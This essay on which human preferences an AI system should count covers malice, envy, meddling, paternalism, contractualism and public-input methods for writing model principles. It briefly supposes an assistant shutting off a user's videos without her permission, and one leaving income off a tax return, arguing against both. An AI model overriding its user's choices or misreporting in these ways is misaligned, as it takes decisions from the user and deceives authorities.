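Ronald Dworkin proposed excluding a much wider class of preferences, those about what other people should get. As Chang explains, Dworkin calls these *external* preferences and separates them from *personal* preferences, which are about a person's own goods and opportunities. A white applicant to a segregated law school might favour segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting, because how well someone does would then depend on other people's respect or affection for them as well as on competing demands for the same resources.

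In Russell's model, kindness as well as malice can change how much a person's well-being counts. If a hundred friends each have a coefficient of 0.02 for Bob's well-being, it has a weight of 1 + 100 × 0.02 = 3, compared with 1 for a recluse's. A hospital's machine that counted these preferences would give the last bed to Bob even if the recluse would benefit twice as much.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out someone's external preferences is undercounting, since it ignores part of what they want. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" assumes what Dworkin needs to prove, and Dworkin later said that it summarised his argument rather than making it. Dworkin's better argument is that utilitarians give everyone's interests equal weight, so they can't be neutral towards a Nazi's preference that Jews should count for less. Chang doesn't think counting that preference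 would be strictly contradictory, but points out that utilitarians who did so would be helping to carry out a theory they consider false.

Harsanyi originally kept kind preferences, including the extra concern people have for family and friends, but by 1988 he excluded all external preferences. Richard Arneson's account of welfare, which Voorhoeve discusses, has a similar effect because it counts only the preferences a rational person would have for herself.

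Excluding kindness causes serious problems. Suppose a mother stays up late to finish her son's costume for a school play. This lowers her wellbeing by 2 and raises his by 1.5, but she weights his wellbeing at 1.5 times her own. For her the net gain is 1.5 × 1.5 − 2 = 0.25, so she is glad to do it. An assistant that ignored her concern for him would calculate a net loss of 0.5 and advise her not to finish it. Chang gives the example of environmentalists who enjoy recycling because they think it is right. If that satisfaction doesn't count, a planner has a reason to make them recycle less. Animals would fare even worse, because Russell's machine gives weight to their interests only as far as people care about them.

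However, counting kindness can be unfair to kind people. Suppose Alice is selfish and Bob's coefficient for her is 0.5. A machine has 13 units of food to share between them, and each person's well-being is the square root of their share. Alice's well-being has a weight of 1.5 in the total, which is highest when she gets 9 units and Bob gets 4, so Bob gets less because he cares about Alice. Russell replies that Bob would be at peace with this and would resist any transfer from Alice to himself, but that doesn't follow from the model. Bob's utility is 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, and equal shares would raise it to about 3.8, so he would welcome a transfer. Russell's reply is more plausible in his other example, where Alice is Bob's newborn daughter and his coefficient would be much higher.

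The machine can avoid both problems by treating kindness differently in different decisions. When it divides food or hospital beds, it should give everyone's own well-being the same weight. When it helps Bob decide what to do with his share, it should count his concern for Alice in full, so that he can give her some if he wants to. Similarly, Chang would count a moral or kind preference when it concerns how someone lives their own life, but not when they want to impose it on others.

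### Envy, pride and goods valued for rank

Malice is less common than envy and pride. *Human Compatible* repeats a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a farmer in Bangladesh after a flood. The farmer had lost his house, his animals and one of his children, but said he was pretty happy because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

In Russell's model, envy makes Alice unhappy in proportion to how far Bob is ahead of her, and pride makes her happy in proportion to how far she is ahead of him. If *e* and *p* are the strengths of her envy and pride, then

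Alice's utility = (1 + *e* + *p*) × her well-being + (*a* − *e* − *p*) × Bob's well-being

Pride and envy therefore lower the weight she gives to Bob, just as malice does. Under the heading "Nasty", slides that Russell prepared in 2019 propose to "zero out" sadism, pride and envy alike. In the book he is more hesitant, and gives good reasons for treating pride and envy separately from sadism.

Envious preferences are hard to detect. Suppose Alice has a caring coefficient of 0.8 and an envy coefficient of 0.5. Her own well-being then has a weight of 1.5 and Bob's has a weight of 0.3, a ratio of five to one. An Alice with no envy and a caring coefficient of only 0.2 has the same ratio, so she makes the same choices. After removing envy, the machine should credit the first Alice with four times as much concern for Bob as the second, but it can't tell which one it is serving. If envy hurts her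 only when Bob is ahead, the machine could learn more by watching how she treats him when he is behind. She will then give up one point of her own well-being to gain him two if her caring coefficient is 0.8, but not if it is 0.2.

Another reason is that people may need some of these feelings. Russell suggests that pride and envy may be essential to self-esteem, especially in their positive forms of self-respect and admiration for others. He also cites psychologists who think that self-esteem depends partly on the standing of the groups people belong to, from nations to a team's supporters. A machine that gave no weight to group standing would have trouble accounting for why people care about football matches.

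The sociologist Thorstein Veblen described the damage done by competition for status in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). In 1977 the economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" for things that people value partly because they are scarce or better than what other people have. Cars, medals, accents and education can all be positional goods. The official who takes bribes to pay for his children's education may care less about what they learn than about getting them ahead of other people's children.

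Suppose two neighbours each have a car worth 3 to them. A bigger car would be no better for getting around, and buying one would mean working extra hours, a loss of 1. If only one neighbour buys a bigger car, the buyer gains 2 from pride and the other loses 2 from envy.

| Who buys the bigger car | First neighbour | Second neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Only the first | 4 | 1 | 5 |
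| Both | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Each neighbour does better by buying the bigger car, whatever the other does. Two assistants, each serving one neighbour, would therefore recommend buying to both, which would leave both worse off than if neither had bought. A machine serving both neighbours would recommend that neither buy, and it wouldn't have to exclude pride and envy to do so, because they cancel out in the sum. Excluding them matters when they don't cancel out. If pride were worth 4 instead of 2, the total with one buyer would be 7, and a machine that maximised the plain sum would recommend that only one neighbour buy, letting that neighbour enjoy feeling superior at the other's expense.

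A machine that excludes pride in rank from what it counts still has to count the practical benefits of rank. A degree from a selective university, for example, may get someone a job that pays the rent, which is part of their own well-being. The machine should also count the loss to whoever would otherwise have got the job.

### The prude and the book

People can also interfere in each other's lives without wishing anyone harm. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) showed that respecting even a little personal liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should too. Sen thinks, for example, that you should be free to choose whether to sleep on your back or your belly, even if most of the community is nosey enough to want you on your back.

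Amartya Sen's best-known example involves a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but would rather make the prude read it.

| Outcome | Prude's ranking | Lewd man's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the book | Best | Worst |
| The prude reads it | Middle | Best |
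| The lewd man reads it | Worst | Middle |

If each man may decide about his own reading, it is better for the lewd man to read the book than for nobody to read it, and better for nobody to read it than for the prude to read it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man. The ranking is therefore circular, and every outcome is worse than some other outcome.

Counting only personal preferences breaks the circle and gives the book to the lewd man, who wants to read it. But both men would prefer that the prude read it. Sen thinks society should sometimes go against a unanimous preference like this when it depends on meddling. Chang instead defends a solution by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who would let people trade their rights. The prude could agree to read the book if the lewd man agreed not to, and stopping them would be paternalistic.

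A preference-learning system should distinguish an actual agreement from a prediction that people would agree. It may infer correctly that both men would prefer the prude to read the book, but it shouldn't give him the book for that reason. Either man might refuse the deal when asked, perhaps because he would be embarrassed to admit what he wanted. Until they both agree, the system should let each man decide what he reads. Gibbard's solution is also easier to accept for a novel than for an injury. If Alice and Bob asked a machine to make them both miserable, their agreement would remove one objection to doing so, but a machine acting out of goodwill would still have no reason to help.

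### Resentment, punishment and religious objections

Harsanyi lists resentment alongside sadism, but resentment can be justified. Suppose Bob took the credit for Alice's work and won a promotion, and she wants him to lose it. A machine that deleted her preference as antisocial would also delete evidence that he had wronged her. The machine should find out what would satisfy her. If she would be content with the credit and a fair chance at the job, she mainly wants something for herself, and the machine should count her preference. If she would still want Bob to suffer after getting both, it can leave that part out.

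People who want wrongdoers punished often have no personal stake. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic games in which players pay to make others worse off, and distinguishes this spite from paying to punish someone who broke a social norm. A system would need to know what the victim had done to tell the two apart, because the payments alone would not be enough.

Russell thinks a policy based on deterrence and prevention could replace revenge and work just as well. Suppose a fine reduces a thief's welfare by 4 and prevents two thefts that would each reduce a victim's welfare by 3. The net gain is 2, without counting anyone's pleasure in seeing him punished. A harsher penalty that reduces his welfare by 10 and prevents three such thefts produces a net loss of 1, however much the public would enjoy it. Someone who believes that thieves deserve to suffer regardless will reject this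 calculation. They are entitled to argue and vote for that view of justice, but the machine shouldn't treat it as a pleasure to add to the total, because the case for a punishment would then grow with the number of people who held the view.

Religious objections to what other people do raise the same problem. Russell says that unhappiness about a broken moral rule is a real consequence, so a machine should give it some but not infinite weight. But a small weight does little to protect one person from many objectors. If a thousand believers each lose 0.01 from knowing that a man works on their holy day, their total loss of 10 outweighs a benefit to him of 8.

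Chang's distinction gives a better answer in most cases. A household robot should respect a believer's wish that nobody cook pork in his pan in a shared kitchen, because that preference is about his own life. It should give no weight to his wish that his neighbour stop cooking pork in her own home. When he objects to building work next door on his holy day, he may want quiet for his own worship or want everyone to observe the day. To find out which, the robot could ask whether he would mind if his neighbour quietly painted a bedroom instead.

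## When satisfying preferences is the wrong aim

A believer who wants to stop his neighbour cooking pork is meddling in her life, and an assistant can meddle in its user's life too. Suppose an assistant correctly concludes that the woman who watches videos past midnight disowns the habit, and one night it shuts the app without asking her. She gets the sleep she wanted, but she could still reasonably be angry, as an adult might be if a parent took her phone away. Several economists and philosophers think she could reasonably object even if the assistant had a better model of her preferences.

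### Purified preferences and the freedom to choose

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. Economists who defend it usually say they aim at what the person would choose without errors of reasoning, attention or self-control, and deny that they are imposing their own values. In 2016 the economist Robert Sugden, writing with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, called this "purifying" preferences and argued that it relies on a bad model of the mind, in which everyone contains a rational agent with consistent preferences who has to act through an error-prone psychological shell. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that context affects choices, but no evidence that this inner agent exists.

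Their example is a cafeteria customer called Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. Even if he could reason without limit, but kept the same appetites, reasoning alone wouldn't tell him which he really prefers, because finding cake more tempting when it is at the front isn't a mistake in logic. *Full-Stack Alignment* similarly points out that anyone who corrects preferences has to decide what counts as full information, which the preferences can't settle.

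This is a good argument against a designer who tries to work out Joe's real preference from his choices. It is weaker when the woman has told her assistant, at noon and again a week later, that she wants to stop watching so late, because she has supplied the standard for judging her choices.

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people. If one menu has everything on another menu and more, it is at least as good for the customer, whatever she would choose. This standard doesn't require her to be consistent, so she can take cake today and fruit tomorrow and regard both choices as her own.

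*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* suggests another reason to protect opportunity. In its mathematical model, experience pulls a user's values towards those that suit her circumstances, while her assistant pulls them back towards its record of her past values. Suppose her circumstances change, so that the value that suits them moves from 0 to 1. If experience pulls with a strength of 0.1 and the assistant with a strength of 0.3, the pulls balance when

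0.1 × (1 − v) = 0.3 × v

which gives *v* = 0.25. She gets only a quarter of the way until the assistant updates its record. Users in the model also rely more on assistants that match their current values, so she may keep trusting the one that holds her back. The model is very simple and has not shown that this happens to real users, but it explains how an assistant could serve someone's known preferences faithfully and stop her developing new ones.

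The bedtime lock is a difficult case for Sugden. It removes an option at midnight, so by his criterion it seems to make the woman worse off, even though she set it herself. He doubts that many people want such restrictions, but in the phone experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, most people who could set time limits chose ones that constrained them. Sugden can reply that being able to set a lock is itself an opportunity, which is a fair defence of a lock she chooses but not of one her assistant imposes.

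### The defence of nudging

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who defend nudges, point out that somebody has to decide how to arrange the food in a cafeteria. Whatever goes at the front will sell better, so the manager may as well put the fruit there, and anyone who wants cake can still get it. They compare a good nudge to a satnav, which suggests a route but lets the driver choose the destination and ignore the directions.

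A savings plan that Thaler designed with Shlomo Benartzi is a good example. Workers agreed in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their pensions, and they could leave the plan at any time. At the first company to try it, 78 per cent of those offered it joined, and their average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent of pay over 40 months.

Those workers had agreed to the plan, but the woman had not agreed to have her videos turned off. The argument that someone must arrange the options also suits cafeterias better than personal assistants, because a manager can't ask every customer where to put the cake, while an assistant can ask its user. The comparison with a satnav works only if the driver has chosen the destination, and an assistant that decides which of the woman's motives are really hers has chosen the destination for her.

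### When to act, ask, warn or stay out

Suppose that stopping the videos is worth *G* to the woman if she disowns the habit and costs her *L* if she doesn't. Let *p* be the probability that she disowns it, *R* the wrong of overriding her without permission, and *c* the cost of interrupting her with a question. If she answers truthfully, then

value of acting without asking = pG − (1 − p)L − R

value of asking first = pG − c

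Asking is therefore better whenever *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*L* + *R*. If *G* and *L* are both 4, *R* is 3, *c* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.9, acting is worth 0.2 and asking is worth 3.1. A better preference model can raise *p* but can't remove *R*, so even if the assistant were certain that she disowned the habit, acting would be worth 1 and asking 3.5.

Russell could treat *R* as one of a person's preferences, since he accepts that people care about how they get what they want. That works for most people, because they dislike being managed, but less well for a woman who has spent thirty years deferring to her husband and wouldn't mind deferring to an assistant too. Her indifference would reduce *R* to zero, but it is a poor reason for the assistant to start making her decisions.

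When a choice mainly affects the user, overriding it is much less wrong if they gave permission in advance, and in an emergency it may be impossible to ask. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks the passer-by should warn him and let him decide.

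| Situation | What the assistant should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for the help in advance and can cancel it | Act | Close the video app at eleven, as she requested |
| Severe harm is almost certain and there is no time to ask | Act, then explain | Stop a payment to an obvious fraudster until she can confirm it |
| Her behaviour suggests that she disowns a habit, but she hasn't said so | Ask | Offer to set a bedtime lock |
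| She may not know about a serious risk | Warn | Mention the debts of a bar she is about to buy |
| She knows the facts and has decided | Stay out | Let her read romance novels |

Asking the same question every night would be a kind of pressure. Once the assistant has an answer, it should wait until something relevant changes before asking again.

### Standards that suit a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a more general argument against aiming at preferences. Their premise is that people construct preferences from reasons and values. Someone choosing a film may judge how funny and how original each one is, weigh these qualities against each other if she can, and then rank the films. The ranking leaves out the reasons she would use to judge a film that isn't on the list.

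They next argue that a person often has no single ranking for a machine to follow. Her preferences may be incomplete, change over time or reflect oppressive expectations, and even consistent preferences can be cruel. They conclude that preferences are evidence of what people value, but that a machine should aim to meet the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant or, for a self-driving car, the rules of the road.

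The first premise doesn't establish this conclusion by itself. Jurors construct a verdict from reasons, yet a court still has to respect it. The other premises matter more, because they show that a machine sometimes needs a standard for choosing between a person's conflicting preferences, or for refusing to act on some of them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already trains models to meet standards, because raters usually judge qualities such as harmlessness rather than what they prefer overall. A rater might find a rude answer funnier and still mark the polite one as better. On this view, the reward model estimates a standard, using the raters' judgements as measurements of it.

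This affects how developers should choose raters. If most raters don't recognise an anti-Semitic trope, the average of their ratings will be a poor measure of harm, even though it represents their opinions well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more say to the people most directly harmed, who also tend to know more about the harm.

They say a good assistant doesn't pretend to know which option is best when a choice is truly hard. It lets the user's values change without manipulating them, and may refuse to help her harm others. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that assistants should respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society. It says an assistant's principles should suit its domain and come from fair deliberation across society.

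Deliberation is important because a profession's standards can be wrong. In a survey published in 1961, about 90 per cent of doctors at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In a similar survey in 1979, 97 per cent of doctors preferred to tell them. A medical assistant that followed the profession's standards in 1961 would have hidden the diagnosis, although surveys of patients had found that most wanted to know.

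Russell would probably answer that people prefer machines that follow good standards. Suppose the man with the late tax return wants his assistant to leave a cash job off it to save him £200 in tax. The loss to each of 30 million taxpayers is less than a thousandth of a penny. If he is poor, the £200 may be worth more to him than to everyone else combined, so a machine that added up preferences about this one return might leave the job off. But Russell could say that a machine used by millions should consider what would happen if it did the same for all of them. Nearly everyone would prefer to live in a society where assistants file honest returns.

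This reply is good and hard to refute, because almost any standard that people would accept is one they can be said to prefer. The remaining disagreement is about who decides. Russell's machine could adopt a standard as soon as it predicted that people would prefer it, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate standards. But they also allow machines to follow norms that people *would* agree to, because real negotiations take a lot of resources. A machine that does this makes much the same kind of prediction as Russell's.

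### Complaints that don't add up

Contractualists think that a rule must be justifiable to each person it affects. This idea underlies Rawls's complaint that utilitarians treat a society as if it were one person, and so ignore the separateness of persons. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), proposed that an act is wrong if nobody could justify it by principles that no one could reasonably reject.

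In Scanlon's best-known example, heavy equipment has fallen on Jones, a technician at a television station, crushing his hand and giving him painful electric shocks. His colleagues can't free him without interrupting a World Cup broadcast for 15 minutes. Suppose that Jones would lose 1,000 units of welfare by waiting until the match ends, and that each of two million viewers would lose 0.001 units from the interruption. The viewers' losses add up to 2,000, so a machine that maximised total welfare would leave Jones where he was. Scanlon instead compares complaints one person at a time. No viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's, so his colleagues should rescue him.

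For Scanlon, disliking a rule isn't enough to veto it. A viewer can't reasonably reject a rule that requires the rescue, because the alternative is far worse for Jones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply the idea to a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. Even if most users say they would enjoy it, developers could still give copyright holders a veto. This case is less clear than Jones's. If the veto would save a novelist only a few pounds but prevent a blind reader from getting an audio version, the reader may have the stronger complaint.

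Contractualists have more difficulty with small risks. Suppose a medical chatbot gives each of ten million people a small benefit of 0.01, but gives one of them fatal advice, a loss of 10,000. If we compare what actually happens to each person, the victim has the strongest complaint and the chatbot should not exist. If we compare people's prospects beforehand, each has an expected loss of 10,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.001, which is less than the 0.01 gain, so everyone could accept the chatbot. Contractualists disagree about which comparison to use. Developers of widely used systems need an answer, because almost everything they release carries some risk of seriously harming someone.

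### Writing a constitution with the public

Several groups have tried to find out what people would agree to. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. The experiment builds on Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model compares answers using a written list of principles, and developers train another model on those comparisons.

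The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, who used a version of the online platform Polis to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates and proposals they considered unsuitable, including one that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing.

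Polis sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that did. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. A statement supported by 99 per cent of the larger group and 62 per cent of the smaller has 87 per cent support overall but scores only 0.61. One supported by 86 per cent of the larger group and 85 per cent of the smaller has slightly less support overall but scores 0.73. The researchers' cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would get into the constitution.

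*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, because the principles most participants choose also govern the rest. The scoring rule partly addresses this objection, but it protects only the groups that the software finds. Suppose the software finds two groups, and 5 per cent of each use wheelchairs. If all the wheelchair users rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90.

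Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on tests covering nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, it was more likely to reframe a question positively than to refuse to answer. The training changed the model, but the researchers had no direct measure of whether it followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet tested how far such a model follows any particular principle.

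### Asking which values are wiser

Popular principles are often vague. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, point out that the Polis participants supported statements such as "The AI should always do the right thing". They propose moral graph elicitation, which instead asks people what matters in a particular situation.

Five hundred Americans, a representative sample by age, sex and political affiliation, each chose one of three questions that a chatbot might receive. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and the third from someone asking about the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol. GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider.

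If someone answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 might ask about a choice they had made and what they had paid attention to. It turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to look for when making that kind of choice. One participant's card, for example, included whether the chatbot could help the girl find people with more life experience to talk to. The interviews produced a card for 97 per cent of participants.

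GPT-4 also wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, which gives a value more credit for improving on highly ranked values.

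About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought their own value ended up in a fair position. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran Polis for comparison, and the method did better on questions about trust and representation. They see evidence that it identifies expertise, because a value they call "informed autonomy" rose in the abortion ranking as more people took part. This was the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion, though it appeared in only about 13 of their 60 conversations.

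Other results are ambiguous. Participants chose values from other people's scenarios as often as values from their own, about 38 per cent of the time. The researchers think this shows that the values apply to new situations, but it might also mean that many of the cards are vague enough to suit almost anything. The stories are a greater concern, because GPT-4 was instructed to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. To test this, researchers could show half the participants a story in which someone moves in the opposite direction. If both halves see a gain in wisdom, they are responding to the storytelling.

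### How OpenAI used public input

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which people judged examples rather than writing principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, around a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 requests and explained the rankings. A model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec.

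People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure is weak evidence that people endorse the Model Spec, because OpenAI chose the requests and answers, and it acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably affected how the model interpreted the rules.

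Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. It accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, and said changes to its highest-level rules were less likely to succeed. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI notes that people judged each request separately, so someone might approve of erotica without considering the safety of children. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' terms, the survey collected preferences before people had weighed all their reasons.

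| Exercise | Who was left out | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | People outside the US and adults who had not read about or discussed generative AI. The researchers could not balance the sample by race. | The researchers trained an experimental model. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights to Claude's constitution, which it credited to this research. |
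| Moral graph elicitation | People outside the US | The researchers produced a graph but had not yet trained a model on it. |
| OpenAI's survey | People who could not read English, and most of the world's countries | OpenAI agreed to change parts of the Model Spec but did not test whether its models then behaved more as participants wanted. |

In the two exercises run with AI companies, the companies kept the final say over their products. That is understandable while the methods are experimental, but it falls short of the negotiated standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want. People who had never read about generative AI may also have had good reasons to object to it, and a chatbot can affect them when their employers, doctors or relatives use one.

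### AI representatives

Deliberation takes time, so researchers are testing whether AI agents can do some of it for people. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public website where agents deliberate on their users' behalf and the group's position can change as users' views change. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) compares three ways to write a policy. People can discuss it with an AI policy writer, send AI agents to argue for them, or leave the policy writer to work alone. Participants report how satisfied they were with each process and whether their agent said things they wouldn't have said.

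*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tests whether AI agents can predict how a real public would deliberate. It uses a 2017 exercise in which South Korean citizens debated whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built agents from participants' answers to the first survey, put them through the same process and compared them with the real panel at each stage. They also checked whether agents changed their positions because of what other agents said or would have changed them anyway. The researchers warn that agents can match a population's demographics and still misrepresent it if the model is wrong about how those demographics relate to opinions.

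Accurate predictions would help find likely objections before a real meeting, but they can't replace people's agreement, any more than they could for the prude and the lewd man. An AI agent that represents someone should show them what it plans to say and let them correct it, then tell them what the group decided while they can still object.
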